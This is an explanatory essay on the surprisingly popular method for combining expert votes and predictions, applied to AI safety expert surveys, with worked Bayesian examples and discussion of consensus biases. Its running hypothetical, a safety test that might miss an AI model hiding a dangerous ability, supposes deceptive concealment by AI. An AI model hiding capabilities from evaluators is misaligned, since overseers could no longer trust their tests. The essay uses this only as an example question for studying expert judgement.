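# The surprisingly popular method and expert judgement in AI safety: does asking for predicted popularity correct consensus bias?

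## Expert surveys, majority votes and predictions of what others will say

The surprisingly popular method is a rule for combining the answers of a group. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. The rule picks the answer that got a larger share of the votes than respondents predicted on average, even if another answer got more votes. Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, published the method in 2017 with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy as a way to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong.

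AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, seems a natural field in which to use the surprisingly popular method. The field relies heavily on expert opinion, and its experts form a small community whose members often share training, employers and reading, so a mistake could spread among them unnoticed. "Consensus bias" is a loose label for this worry and covers several different errors, only some of which the method may correct. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses the method to settle an AI safety question. The available evidence comes from other subjects and from surveys in which AI researchers guessed one another's views.

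### Answers that nobody can check in time

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgements when data are scarce. Nuclear engineers have used it to estimate the odds of accidents too rare to leave much of a record. The simplest form is a questionnaire that each expert fills in alone. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to have 272 experts from several countries set priorities among AI risks.

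A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. Many of the most important questions in AI safety can't be checked this way. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In a scenario where AI capabilities advance rapidly, they attributed roughly two-thirds of all such risk this century to AI. A few years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether these estimates are right, and a catastrophe would settle only part of the question, too late to help prevent it. Meanwhile, governments have to decide what to regulate, and companies have to decide what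 to release.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, defends asking anyway in the *FAQ* on its own surveys. It argues that policy decisions already are "big bets on guesses about the future". A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is guessing at the harms and benefits, whether or not it admits this. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. The *FAQ* also warns against treating the resulting numbers as reliable forecasts.

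That argument for surveying experts seems right, but it leaves open what to do with two thousand answers that disagree.

### Who gets asked

The best-known survey in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and the organisers paid people to respond. Both choices were meant to keep researchers who already had strong views about danger from being overrepresented.

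"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers up to that time. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question was 2060. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

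Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the *FAQ* published on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon". A team at University College London (UCL) also surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 and published a first account in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that the UCL survey had 4,260 respondents, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at only 4%. The newest result is in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023 Grace's respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

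It is hard to tell from these surveys what experts think. Karanam, writing for the UCL team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not." Grace's survey became famous for nearly the opposite message. Both can be accurate, since a person may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But a policymaker who saw only one survey would get a very different picture of the profession from one who saw only the other.

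The choice of question also affects who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to Grace's survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts accepts that some researchers don't respond because of their opinions, and guesses from a tiny informal poll that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents.

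Most of these respondents are not AI safety researchers, either. Only 10.3% of those in the 2023 survey said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and might lack skill at forecasting. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group. AI Impacts fairly uses this to show that a worried minority did not create the headline figure. But the match also suggests that the figure may reflect expertise less than one would like, and 5% is a round number that people tend to choose when they mean "small but not zero".

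### What a majority is worth

Surveys like Grace's usually report a median or an average. A median is similar to a majority vote, because a median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or higher. So the question of when to trust a majority applies to survey medians too.

The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet gave the classic answer in 1785. Take a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and an odd number of voters. Condorcet's jury theorem has two premises:

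- Each voter is right more often than not. In the simplest version every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
- Voters err independently. Once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one voter got it wrong reveals nothing about whether the next one did.

If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

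Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in either case, so its chance of being right is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than one voter's 0.6. If each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority of three improves on a single voter by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive only when *p* is between one half and one.

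The majority's advantage grows quickly with the number of voters. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time. With 1,001 voters who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. At least one premise must fail in practice, because otherwise a survey of two thousand AI researchers would be close to infallible on any yes-or-no question, which nobody believes.

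Even people who know a subject well can be wrong more often than right on a particular question if a clue misleads them. For example, most people who know that Philadelphia is a large, historic city will wrongly agree that it is the capital of Pennsylvania. When voters are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

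The assumption that respondents err independently is harder to defend, as the 2023 survey shows unusually clearly. Grace's team gave a random half of respondents fixed probabilities and asked in which years a milestone would reach them, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers placed a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while the second group's placed it 34 years away. Because the groups were assigned at random, they must have known much the same things. The wording shifted the answers of hundreds of researchers in the same direction, and adding another thousand respondents would not have cancelled the shift.

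Some shared errors may also develop more slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters tend to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The pattern rests on a limited dataset, and the jump from 2060 to 2047 in a single year shows that researchers sometimes change their minds quickly. Still, if forecasters take their sense of a reasonable date from one another, their answers are not independent, however many forecasters there are.

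A vote count alone doesn't show whether the majority is right. Suppose 65 of 100 experts answer yes. Panels whose members are each right 65% of the time would typically produce that count if the correct answer were yes, but so would panels whose members are each right 35% of the time if the correct answer were no. A record of how the same experts did on similar questions would help a great deal, but the questions that most need an answer have no such record. Any help therefore has to come from something else the experts can provide when they are surveyed.

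### Guessing what the others will say

Experts can also guess what other experts will say. Economists have long associated such guesses with a loss of information, mainly because of John Maynard Keynes. In 1936 Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference of all the readers. To win, a reader sets aside their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick. The others are doing the same, so a careful player has to guess what the others will guess, and Keynes thought some players carried this reasoning even further. As a result, the winning faces may be ones that nobody finds especially pretty.

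Something similar would happen to a panel of experts whose reputations depended on agreeing with the group. Suppose 100 researchers must say whether a safety test would catch an AI model that was hiding a dangerous ability. Privately, 60 think it would and 40 think it would not, and everyone expects a clear majority to say yes. If each of them gains by siding with the majority, all 100 say yes, and the survey does not record the views of the 40 who disagreed, who may have had good reasons.

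The surprisingly popular method also asks people to guess what others will say, but it records the guess separately from the vote. Each of the 100 researchers gives their own answer and then estimates what share of the panel will say yes, so a dissenter can vote no while predicting that yes will win easily. Suppose the researchers predict on average that 75% will say yes, but only 60% do. "Yes" wins the vote but falls 15 percentage points short of its predicted share, while "no" gets 40% against a predicted 25%. The method therefore selects "no", because it was more popular than predicted. A player in Keynes's contest succeeds by matching their choice to everyone else's, whereas this method uses the difference between the votes and the predictions and doesn't reward anyone for agreeing with the majority.

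Grace's 2023 survey came close to asking for such a prediction. It asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". But the survey did not ask in which direction they disagreed, or what share of their colleagues would give any particular answer, so it produced no prediction to compare with the vote.

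It is unclear whether the extra question would have been worth asking. In the example above, the method overruled 60 researchers using predictions that those same 60 helped to make. If they were wrong about the safety test, it is not obvious why their predictions about their colleagues' answers should help reveal the majority's mistake.

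## The surprisingly popular rule and why it works for ideal respondents

The predictions help because they carry information about how people would have voted if the other answer were true. McCoy's doctoral thesis, *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (2018), which expands on the 2017 paper, gives an example with doctors judging a tumour. Doctors may have sensible reasons to lean towards "malignant". Suppose that 65% of them would say "malignant" if the tumour were benign, and 90% would say it if the tumour were malignant. If 65% of a panel votes "malignant", that is a clear majority, but it is also the result to expect from a benign tumour.

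Anyone who knew both percentages could ignore the majority and infer the diagnosis from the vote count. The organiser of a survey rarely knows them, but the doctors may know roughly how their colleagues vote in each case. Since they don't know which case they are facing, they will predict between 65% and 90%, perhaps 80% on average. The actual vote for "malignant" is then lower than predicted, which suggests that the majority is wrong.

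### The rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turn this idea into an exact rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. On a yes-or-no question, the vote share of "yes" is the fraction of the panel that votes yes, and its predicted share is the plain average of everyone's estimates of that fraction. The surprisingly popular answer is "yes" if the vote share is higher than the predicted share, and "no" if it is lower.

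The gaps for "yes" and "no" are always equal and opposite, so the two answers can't both be surprisingly popular. The organiser needs no knowledge of the subject and no record of the respondents' past performance.

### Two questions with identical votes

Prelec and colleagues asked 33 people from the MIT community whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Someone who knows that the capital is Harrisburg can usually guess that many people don't. The same respondents also judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and most correctly said yes.

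To explain the difference, Prelec and colleagues built a small model of each question, using invented numbers chosen so that the votes came out the same. The people in the model are ideal respondents, meaning that they know how evidence is distributed in each possible world and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. They start with the same prior, which is the probability of each answer given the evidence they all share. Each then receives a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and votes for the answer they now think is more likely.

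In the Philadelphia model, the shared evidence that Philadelphia is a large and famous city favours "yes" by 7 to 5. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20/21 of the panel would vote "yes". In the actual world, where it isn't, 2/3 do. Respondents know both fractions but not which world they are in.

Consider a respondent whose signal points to yes. The probability that Philadelphia is the capital and that she gets this signal is 7/12 × 20/21 = 5/9. The probability that it is not the capital and that she gets the signal anyway is 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18. The first figure is twice the second, so she gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. Her prediction of the yes vote averages the two worlds, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

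2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%.

For a respondent whose signal points to no, the corresponding figures are 7/12 × 1/21 = 1/36 and 5/12 × 1/3 = 5/36. He gives "no" a probability of 5/6, and predicts that the yes vote will be

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.

So even the no voters, who are fairly sure of their answer, expect to be heavily outvoted. Two thirds of the panel vote yes, so the average predicted share for "yes" is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. Its actual share is 67%, which is 14 points lower, so the rule correctly selects "no" even though "yes" wins the vote.

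In the Columbia model, the prior favours "no" by 2 to 1. If Columbia is the capital, 2/3 of the panel vote yes, and if it isn't, only 1/6 do. By the same calculation, yes voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and predict a yes vote of 1/2. No voters give "no" a probability of 5/6 and predict a yes vote of 1/4. The average predicted yes vote is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12, or 42%. Columbia is the capital, so the actual yes vote is 67%, 25 points above the prediction. This time the rule and the majority both pick "yes", the correct answer.

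| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes vote if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes vote if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual vote share of "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes voters' confidence in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Predicted share of "yes" | 17/21 | 5/12 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

### Why confidence can't settle the matter

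A common way to correct a mistaken majority is to give more weight to people who are more confident. This can't give the right answer for both cities, because the votes and confidences are the same for both while the correct answers differ. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gives "yes" both times, trusting the most confident group gives "no" both times, and averaging everyone's probabilities gives exactly 50% both times. Any other formula that uses only votes and confidences must also give the same answer for both cities, so it will be wrong about one of them.

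The first theorem in the 2017 paper generalises this result. It starts with a record of how many ideal respondents, in a panel of any size, hold each set of probabilities. For any answer that no respondent has ruled out completely, Prelec and colleagues show how to construct a prior and a distribution of signals that would have produced exactly this record if that answer were true.

The votes and confidences of the panel in the table are consistent with either answer being true. Suppose "yes" is true. By Bayes' rule, the overall frequency of each signal, averaged over both worlds, must be proportional to its frequency in the actual panel divided by the probability its holders assign to the true answer. This is 2/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1 for "yes" voters and 1/3 ÷ 1/6 = 2 for "no" voters. So a third of all signals point to "yes" and two thirds to "no", which implies a prior of 1/3 for "yes", as in the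 Columbia model. Now suppose "no" is true. The same divisions give 2 and 2/5, so the signals split 5 to 1 in favour of "yes" and the prior for "yes" is 7/12, as in the Philadelphia model.

A person's confidence combines evidence everyone shares with evidence only that person has, and the final number doesn't show how much came from each. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Libgober, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose one signal leaves people 75% sure of something and another leaves them 25% sure. They may have started at 50%, if the two signals are equally common, but otherwise they could have started anywhere between 25% and 75%. Most surveys of AI researchers collect only the respondents' own estimates, so neither more replies nor a better way of averaging them would solve this problem.

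### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

The paper's second theorem justifies the rule. If there are two possible answers and not everyone votes for the correct one, ideal respondents will on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer. Let *a* be the share of votes for the correct answer in the actual world, and *b* the share it would get in the counterfactual world, where the other answer is true. The proof has three steps.

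**The correct answer is more common in the actual world, so *a* is greater than *b*.** People vote for an answer when they find it likely enough, so those who vote for the correct answer give it a higher probability than those who vote against it. The prior, held before anyone receives a signal, is an average of the two groups' probabilities, so it lies between them. Voters for the correct answer therefore give it a probability above the prior. By Bayes' rule, this can only happen if votes for the answer are more common when it is true. The ratio *a*/*b* equals the odds that these voters give the correct answer, divided by the prior odds. In the Philadelphia model, the no voters give "no" odds of 5 to 1 and the prior odds are 5 to 7, so the ratio is 7. This matches the no vote's share, which is 1/3 in the actual world and 1/21 in the counterfactual one.

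**Every prediction lies between *b* and *a*.** A respondent who gives the actual world a probability of *q* predicts that the correct answer will get *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* of the votes. This prediction is below the actual share, *a*, by (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*), unless the respondent is certain of the truth, in which case it equals *a*.

**So the average prediction is too low.** If the panel's average probability for the actual world is *q̄*, the correct answer beats its predicted share by

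gap = (1 − *q̄*)(*a* − *b*).

In both city models *q̄* is 1/2. For Philadelphia *a* − *b* is 2/7, so the gap in favour of "no" is 1/7, or 14 points. For Columbia *a* − *b* is 1/2, and the gap in favour of "yes" is 1/4, or 25 points.

The proof does not require the correct answer to win a majority, in the actual world or in any other. It also explains why the predictions of mistaken people help. In the Philadelphia model, the yes voters are wrong about the capital but know how people would vote in each world. Because they put too much weight on the wrong world, they predict an even lower no vote, so the actual vote for no, the correct answer, exceeds the predicted vote by more.

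Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, prove a version of this result for two worlds and two signals. They also show that people who have received a signal expect it to be more common than other people do, and that both groups' predictions stay within the range between the signal's frequencies in the two worlds. In the Philadelphia model, the yes vote is 67% in the actual world and 95% in the counterfactual world. People who vote no predict 71%, and people who vote yes predict 86%.

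The formula for the gap also shows that a larger gap doesn't mean a more trustworthy answer. If nearly everyone on the panel is sure of the truth, *q̄* is close to 1 and the gap is tiny. A panel that knows very little can also produce a tiny gap, because its votes would look much the same in either world. Only the sign of the gap matters for ideal respondents, but real respondents make errors, which can reverse the sign more easily when the gap is small.

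If the votes would be the same in both worlds, *a* equals *b* and the rule cannot tell the worlds apart. This could easily happen with questions about unlikely disasters. Most respondents in Grace's 2023 survey thought human extinction from AI unlikely, so in a plain vote most would say no whatever their private evidence. Theorem 2 allows for this by letting the organiser set a different cutoff, such as "vote yes if you think the chance is above 5%". The proof still holds if everyone applies the same cutoff and the votes are not unanimous.

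Schoenebeck and Tao suggest another way round the problem, using the example of a university department that is hiring. A professor who thought a candidate had a 10% chance of being good might raise this to 30% after an interview and still vote to reject. So in their questionnaire, they ask whether the interview made the professor more or less inclined to accept the candidate. The answer reveals the private signal, which a vote to reject would have hidden.

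### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, comparing each answer's vote share with its predicted share may not single out one answer. Both the correct answer and a wrong one may receive a larger share of votes than predicted, and the wrong one may exceed its prediction by a wider margin.

Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different score, the prediction-normalised vote, which keeps the predictions of each group of voters separate. To score an answer *k*, the organiser takes each answer *i*, including *k* itself, and divides the share of votes that *k*'s voters predict for *i* by the share that *i*'s voters predict for *k*. The organiser then adds up these ratios and multiplies the total by *k*'s actual vote share.

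In the Philadelphia model, yes voters predict that 1/7 of the panel will vote no, and no voters predict that 5/7 will vote yes. The score for "yes" is 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8. The score for "no" is 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2, so "no" wins again.

By Bayes' rule, the sum of ratios equals 1 divided by the average vote share for *k* across all the possible worlds. The score is therefore *k*'s actual vote share divided by its average share, which is proportional to the probability that *k*'s voters give to the true answer. The highest score thus goes to the people who would be least surprised to learn the true answer, even though the organiser doesn't know it.

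Choosing the answer those people voted for also requires assuming that the voters for each answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This assumption can fail. In a counterexample from the paper's supplement, the people who vote for A give it 40% and split the rest evenly between B and C, while the people who vote for B give B 55% and A 45%. If A is true, B's voters are the least surprised, and the method wrongly selects B.

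Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, give a full example of this kind, using average probabilities instead of vote shares. Each of their three groups considers a different answer the most likely, but the first answer gets 40% from its own supporters and 45% and 44% from the other two groups. When the first answer is true, its average probability is only 0.2 percentage points above what its own supporters predicted, while the second answer's is 2.6 points above, so the surprisingly popular rule wrongly picks the second answer. The prediction-normalised vote makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that the surprisingly popular rule is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible worlds.

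Sometimes nobody votes for the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues imagine three equally likely coins. One lands heads two thirds of the time, one lands tails two thirds of the time, and one is fair. The actual coin is fair, and each respondent sees one toss of it. Those who see heads think the heads-biased coin is most likely, those who see tails think the tails-biased coin is most likely, and the fair coin gets no votes. An organiser who also collects everyone's full probabilities can still identify it. Both groups give the fair coin a probability of 1/3, and their predictions about each other are symmetrical, so that coin must produce equal numbers of heads and tails, which matches what the respondents report seeing. But this takes much more information than a vote and a prediction, which is a good reason to give a panel two answers to choose from when the question allows it.

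### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee for two answers rests on these premises:

- All respondents start from the same prior.
- They know how signals are distributed in each possible world, and so how the votes would split, and they reason correctly from this knowledge.
- Once the true answer is fixed, their signals are independent of one another and follow the same distribution.
- The panel is so large that chance no longer affects the vote shares.
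- Everyone votes and predicts honestly.

Unlike Condorcet's theorem, the surprisingly popular rule does not require each voter to be right more often than not, which is a real gain. It still requires voters to be independent, and it adds requirements about what they know about one another.

A common prior matters because, as Libgober shows, if people with different signals may also start from different priors, every possible pattern of predictions is consistent with the model. McCoy illustrates the danger with what he calls the "crazy, secret sect objection". A sect leader tells his followers that the world will end tomorrow, and a pollster then asks the whole population whether it will. If one person in a thousand says yes, but people had predicted one in ten thousand on average, the surprisingly popular answer is that the world will end tomorrow.

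McCoy suggests that the sect might break the model's assumptions in two ways. Outsiders may not know how common the sect's "signal" is, or members and outsiders may have started with different priors. Both explanations seem right, but neither helps a pollster who has only the votes and predictions, since a group with a delusion and a group with inside knowledge can produce the same numbers. This example should concern both sceptics of AI risk and the people they disagree with.

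The rule can still work when respondents make errors in predicting other people's votes. They might skip the averaging and predict the vote in whichever world they think more likely, which in the Philadelphia model raises the predicted share of "yes" from 81% to 86%. Or they might ignore their own signal and predict from the prior alone, which gives 83%. "No" still wins in both cases. In general, errors don't change the result if the average prediction stays on the correct side of the vote share. In the Philadelphia model, the average prediction for "yes" could be up to 14 points below 81% and "no" would still win.

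Some errors do change the result. People who find the prediction too hard may say 50%, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. If 46% of the Philadelphia panel did this, whichever way they voted, the gap between the predicted and actual vote shares would disappear, and if any more did, the rule would choose the majority's wrong answer. McCoy also warns about the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to assume that others know it too. If the no voters in the Philadelphia model believed that more than 71% of the panel would also vote no, the predicted share of "yes" would fall below its vote share and the rule would choose "yes". The rule therefore depends on informed people realising that they are in a minority, or at least not overestimating too much how many others agree with them.

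Respondents can be independent in the required sense and still share evidence, provided everyone has it and knows that everyone has it, because such evidence belongs in the prior. Problems arise when many people receive the same signal together, such as a misleading result that half the panel heard about from the same colleague. Chen and colleagues show for a related method that some dependence is tolerable if each person's signal is nearly independent of almost everyone else's. The effects of small cliques then cancel out in a large enough panel. They warn that this result doesn't cover voters who all get their information from the same few unreliable news sources. AI safety researchers who read the same papers and forums may be closer to those voters than to Chen and colleagues' favourable example, people reviewing a product from their own experience.

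The argument assumes a very large panel so that vote shares match the probabilities in the model. A panel of thirty can only approximate those probabilities. Honesty matters because a respondent who wants "yes" to win can help by predicting a very low yes vote. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards surprisingly common answers and accurate predictions, is meant to discourage this.

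### When the evidence itself is misleading

Even if every premise holds, the rule can only find the answer that the panel's evidence best supports. Prelec and colleagues note that this answer may be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They recommend making this explicit in the question, for example by asking whether, "given current evidence", global temperature is more likely than not to increase by more than 5%, rather than whether it will.

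The change of wording matters for AI safety. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a safety test for hidden dangerous abilities, no researcher has yet encountered a model that can defeat the test. The panel would have the same evidence whether or not such a model is possible, so its votes and predictions would also be the same. The panel might correctly answer that current evidence suggests the test works, but the first model able to defeat the test would still pass it.

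## What consensus bias can mean, and which kinds the rule corrects

Writers use "consensus bias" for different things. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, use it for people's tendency to rely too much on their own opinion when guessing how common it is. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wrote that his scoring rule "removes all bias in favor of consensus", meaning that people with a rare opinion can expect to earn most by stating it honestly. Someone who worries about consensus bias in a panel of AI safety researchers may mean either of these, or that the panel counts the same evidence many times, that its members misread one another, or that they are all wrong. The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule was designed to correct only the repeated counting of evidence.

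### Counting shared evidence once per voter

Shared-information bias arises when voters rely on the same evidence and the vote counts it once for each of them. Prelec and colleagues found a clear case when they asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, whether 20th-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. The professionals knew that most art is cheap, so each had a sensible reason to guess low about an unfamiliar piece. But because they all relied on that fact, the majority verdict counted it many times. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more than $30,000, and the majority had only a 10% chance.

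The rule corrects this in the following example. Suppose the shared evidence makes "cheap" three times as likely as "expensive". Each expert has a 40% chance of noticing a sign of quality if the work is expensive and a 10% chance if it is cheap. An expert who notices the sign thinks "expensive" more likely, by 4 to 3, and votes for it. An expert who doesn't thinks "cheap" more likely, by 9 to 2.

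If the work is expensive, 40% of a large panel vote "expensive" and are outvoted. But 40% is the share an expensive work should produce, and four times the share a cheap one would. Experts who saw the sign predict that 27% will vote "expensive", and the others predict 15%, for an average of 20%. "Expensive" gets 20 points more than predicted, so the rule selects it. In this example, it needs only 17.5% of the votes to be surprisingly popular. In the real art data, the rule lowered the threshold from 50% to about 25%.

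Respondents know that most art is cheap, so fewer of them vote "expensive". They also expect a low vote for "expensive" for the same reason, so comparing the vote with the prediction removes the effect of this knowledge.

### Seeing one's own view as common

The false-consensus effect concerns predictions rather than votes. Textbooks such as Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's *False Consensus Effect* define it as overestimating how many others share one's views. The psychologists who named it, Ross, Greene and House, made a weaker claim in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They said that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it think it is. A tightrope walker knows that few people walk tightropes, but may still think it less odd than other people do.

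Ross and colleagues gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The students estimated how many of their peers would choose each option and then said what they would do themselves. In a later study, the researchers actually asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The table covers three of the stories and one of the boards, which read "Repent". The last two columns show the results of applying the surprisingly popular rule to the published averages.

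| Choice | Vote share | Predicted by those who chose it | Predicted by the others | Predicted share | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use one's filmed praise in an advert | 66% | 76% | 57% | 69% | Refuse |
| Write term papers individually, not in groups | 80% | 67% | 46% | 63% | Individually |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% | 61% | Contest |
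| Wear the "Repent" board | 50% | 64% | 23% | 43% | Wear it |

None of these choices has a correct answer, so the gaps can't come from anyone's knowledge of the truth.

A little algebra explains where they come from. Let *x* be the share of the panel that votes yes. Yes voters predict on average that *q* + *d* will vote yes, and no voters predict *q* − *d*. So *q* is the midpoint between the two sides, and *d* is how far each side leans towards its own answer. The predicted share is

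*x*(*q* + *d*) + (1 − *x*)(*q* − *d*) = *q* + *d*(2*x* − 1).

Suppose the midpoint is exactly right, so *q* = *x*. The predicted share of "yes" then exceeds its vote share by *d*(2*x* − 1), which is positive whenever "yes" has the majority and *d* is above zero. If 60% vote "yes" and each side leans 10 points, the predicted share is 60 + 10 × 0.2 = 62%. "No" then gets two points more than predicted, so it wins. The minority answer wins whether or not it is correct, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's evidence about the question.

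The supermarket story is very close to this case. The midpoint of the two sides' predictions was 66%, which matched the vote, and each side leaned about 9 points toward its own choice. That was enough to make refusal, the minority choice, surprisingly popular. With the "Repent" board, each side leaned further, by about 20 points, but the students split evenly, so the leanings cancelled out.

Predictions can also be too close to 50%, which produces the opposite error. Four in five students preferred individual term papers, but the midpoint of the predictions was only 57%. Although each group's predictions leaned towards its own choice, the majority answer was 17 points more popular than predicted. If people know which side is ahead but underestimate its lead, the majority answer will look surprisingly popular whether or not it is right.

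*Predictions in the Surprisingly Popular Method* (Hanswijk, 2017), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, gives an example in which 30% of respondents vote for the correct answer. If respondents predict that 20% will vote for it, the rule picks it. If many respondents guess their predictions at random and raise the average to 40%, the rule picks the wrong answer. Random guesses average about 50%, so in this example the rule starts to fail once a third of the panel guesses. Prelec and colleagues found that 56% of predictions in their trivia quiz lay between 40% and 60%, compared with 19% among art professionals.

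In the algebra so far, both sides lean equally, but in practice they may not. If yes voters lean 10 points and no voters lean 20 in the 60% example, the predicted share falls from 62% to 58%, so the majority answer wins. An organiser who suspects projection therefore can't be sure which side it helped.

### How much projection is reasonable

Ross and colleagues treated the effect as a bias and suggested several possible causes: people mostly know others like themselves, their own choice comes to mind more easily, and believing that it is common makes it feel appropriate. People also fill in details missing from a vague question, then assume that everyone else imagined the same ones. All of this could easily happen among AI researchers, especially if a survey asks about "advanced AI" without defining it.

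In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reanalysed Ross and colleagues' data and argued that some projection is rational. Your own opinion is evidence about other people's because it is one observation from the same population. Suppose you think a new food is equally likely to be liked by any percentage of people. If you try it and like it, your best estimate by Bayes' rule is that 2/3 of people will like it. Someone who dislikes it should estimate 1/3, so the two of you can disagree by 33 points without either making a mistake. Dawes (1999) remarked that psychologists speak of a "false consensus effect" when the single observation behind such an inference is about oneself.

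Vanberg, in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, makes the same point with a model closer to Prelec's. The world has two equally likely states, and each person's private signal matches the true state with probability *p*. Another person receives the same signal as you with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.58 when *p* is 0.7. You should then expect 58% of other people to act as you do, even though your action depends only on your signal.

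The surprisingly popular rule already allows for projection of this kind. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe respondents as treating their own answer as an "informative sample of one". *d* is about 7 points in the Philadelphia model and 12.5 in the Columbia model. The rule gets both cities right because the midpoint *q*, 79% for Philadelphia and 37.5% for Columbia, is far from the vote of 67%.

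Projection can do harm only when it exceeds the ideal amount. If each side leans an extra *e* points towards its own answer, the majority's predicted share rises by *e*(2*x* − 1), where *x* is its actual share. For Philadelphia, this would push the result further towards "no", the correct answer. But the extra lean can overturn a correct majority that exceeds its predicted share by a small margin. If a 70% majority is right and the margin is 3 points, an extra lean of 10 points raises the prediction by 4 points, and the rule switches to the wrong answer.

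In the ideal model with two possible worlds, everyone's prediction falls on the same side of the actual vote, or exactly on it. For Philadelphia both groups predict too many yes votes, and for Columbia both predict too few. In the supermarket story, however, one group predicted 57% and the other 76%, when the actual figure was 66%. An organiser can check for this pattern, because average predictions that clearly fall on both sides of the actual vote mean that respondents aren't reasoning as the model assumes. They may still be reasoning sensibly, since Dawes's two tasters could also end up on either side of the truth. But if the people on a panel knew as little about one another as those tasters, their average prediction for the majority answer would be 1/3 + *x*/3, where *x* is its actual share. That is always below *x* when *x* is above one half, so the rule would repeat the majority vote.

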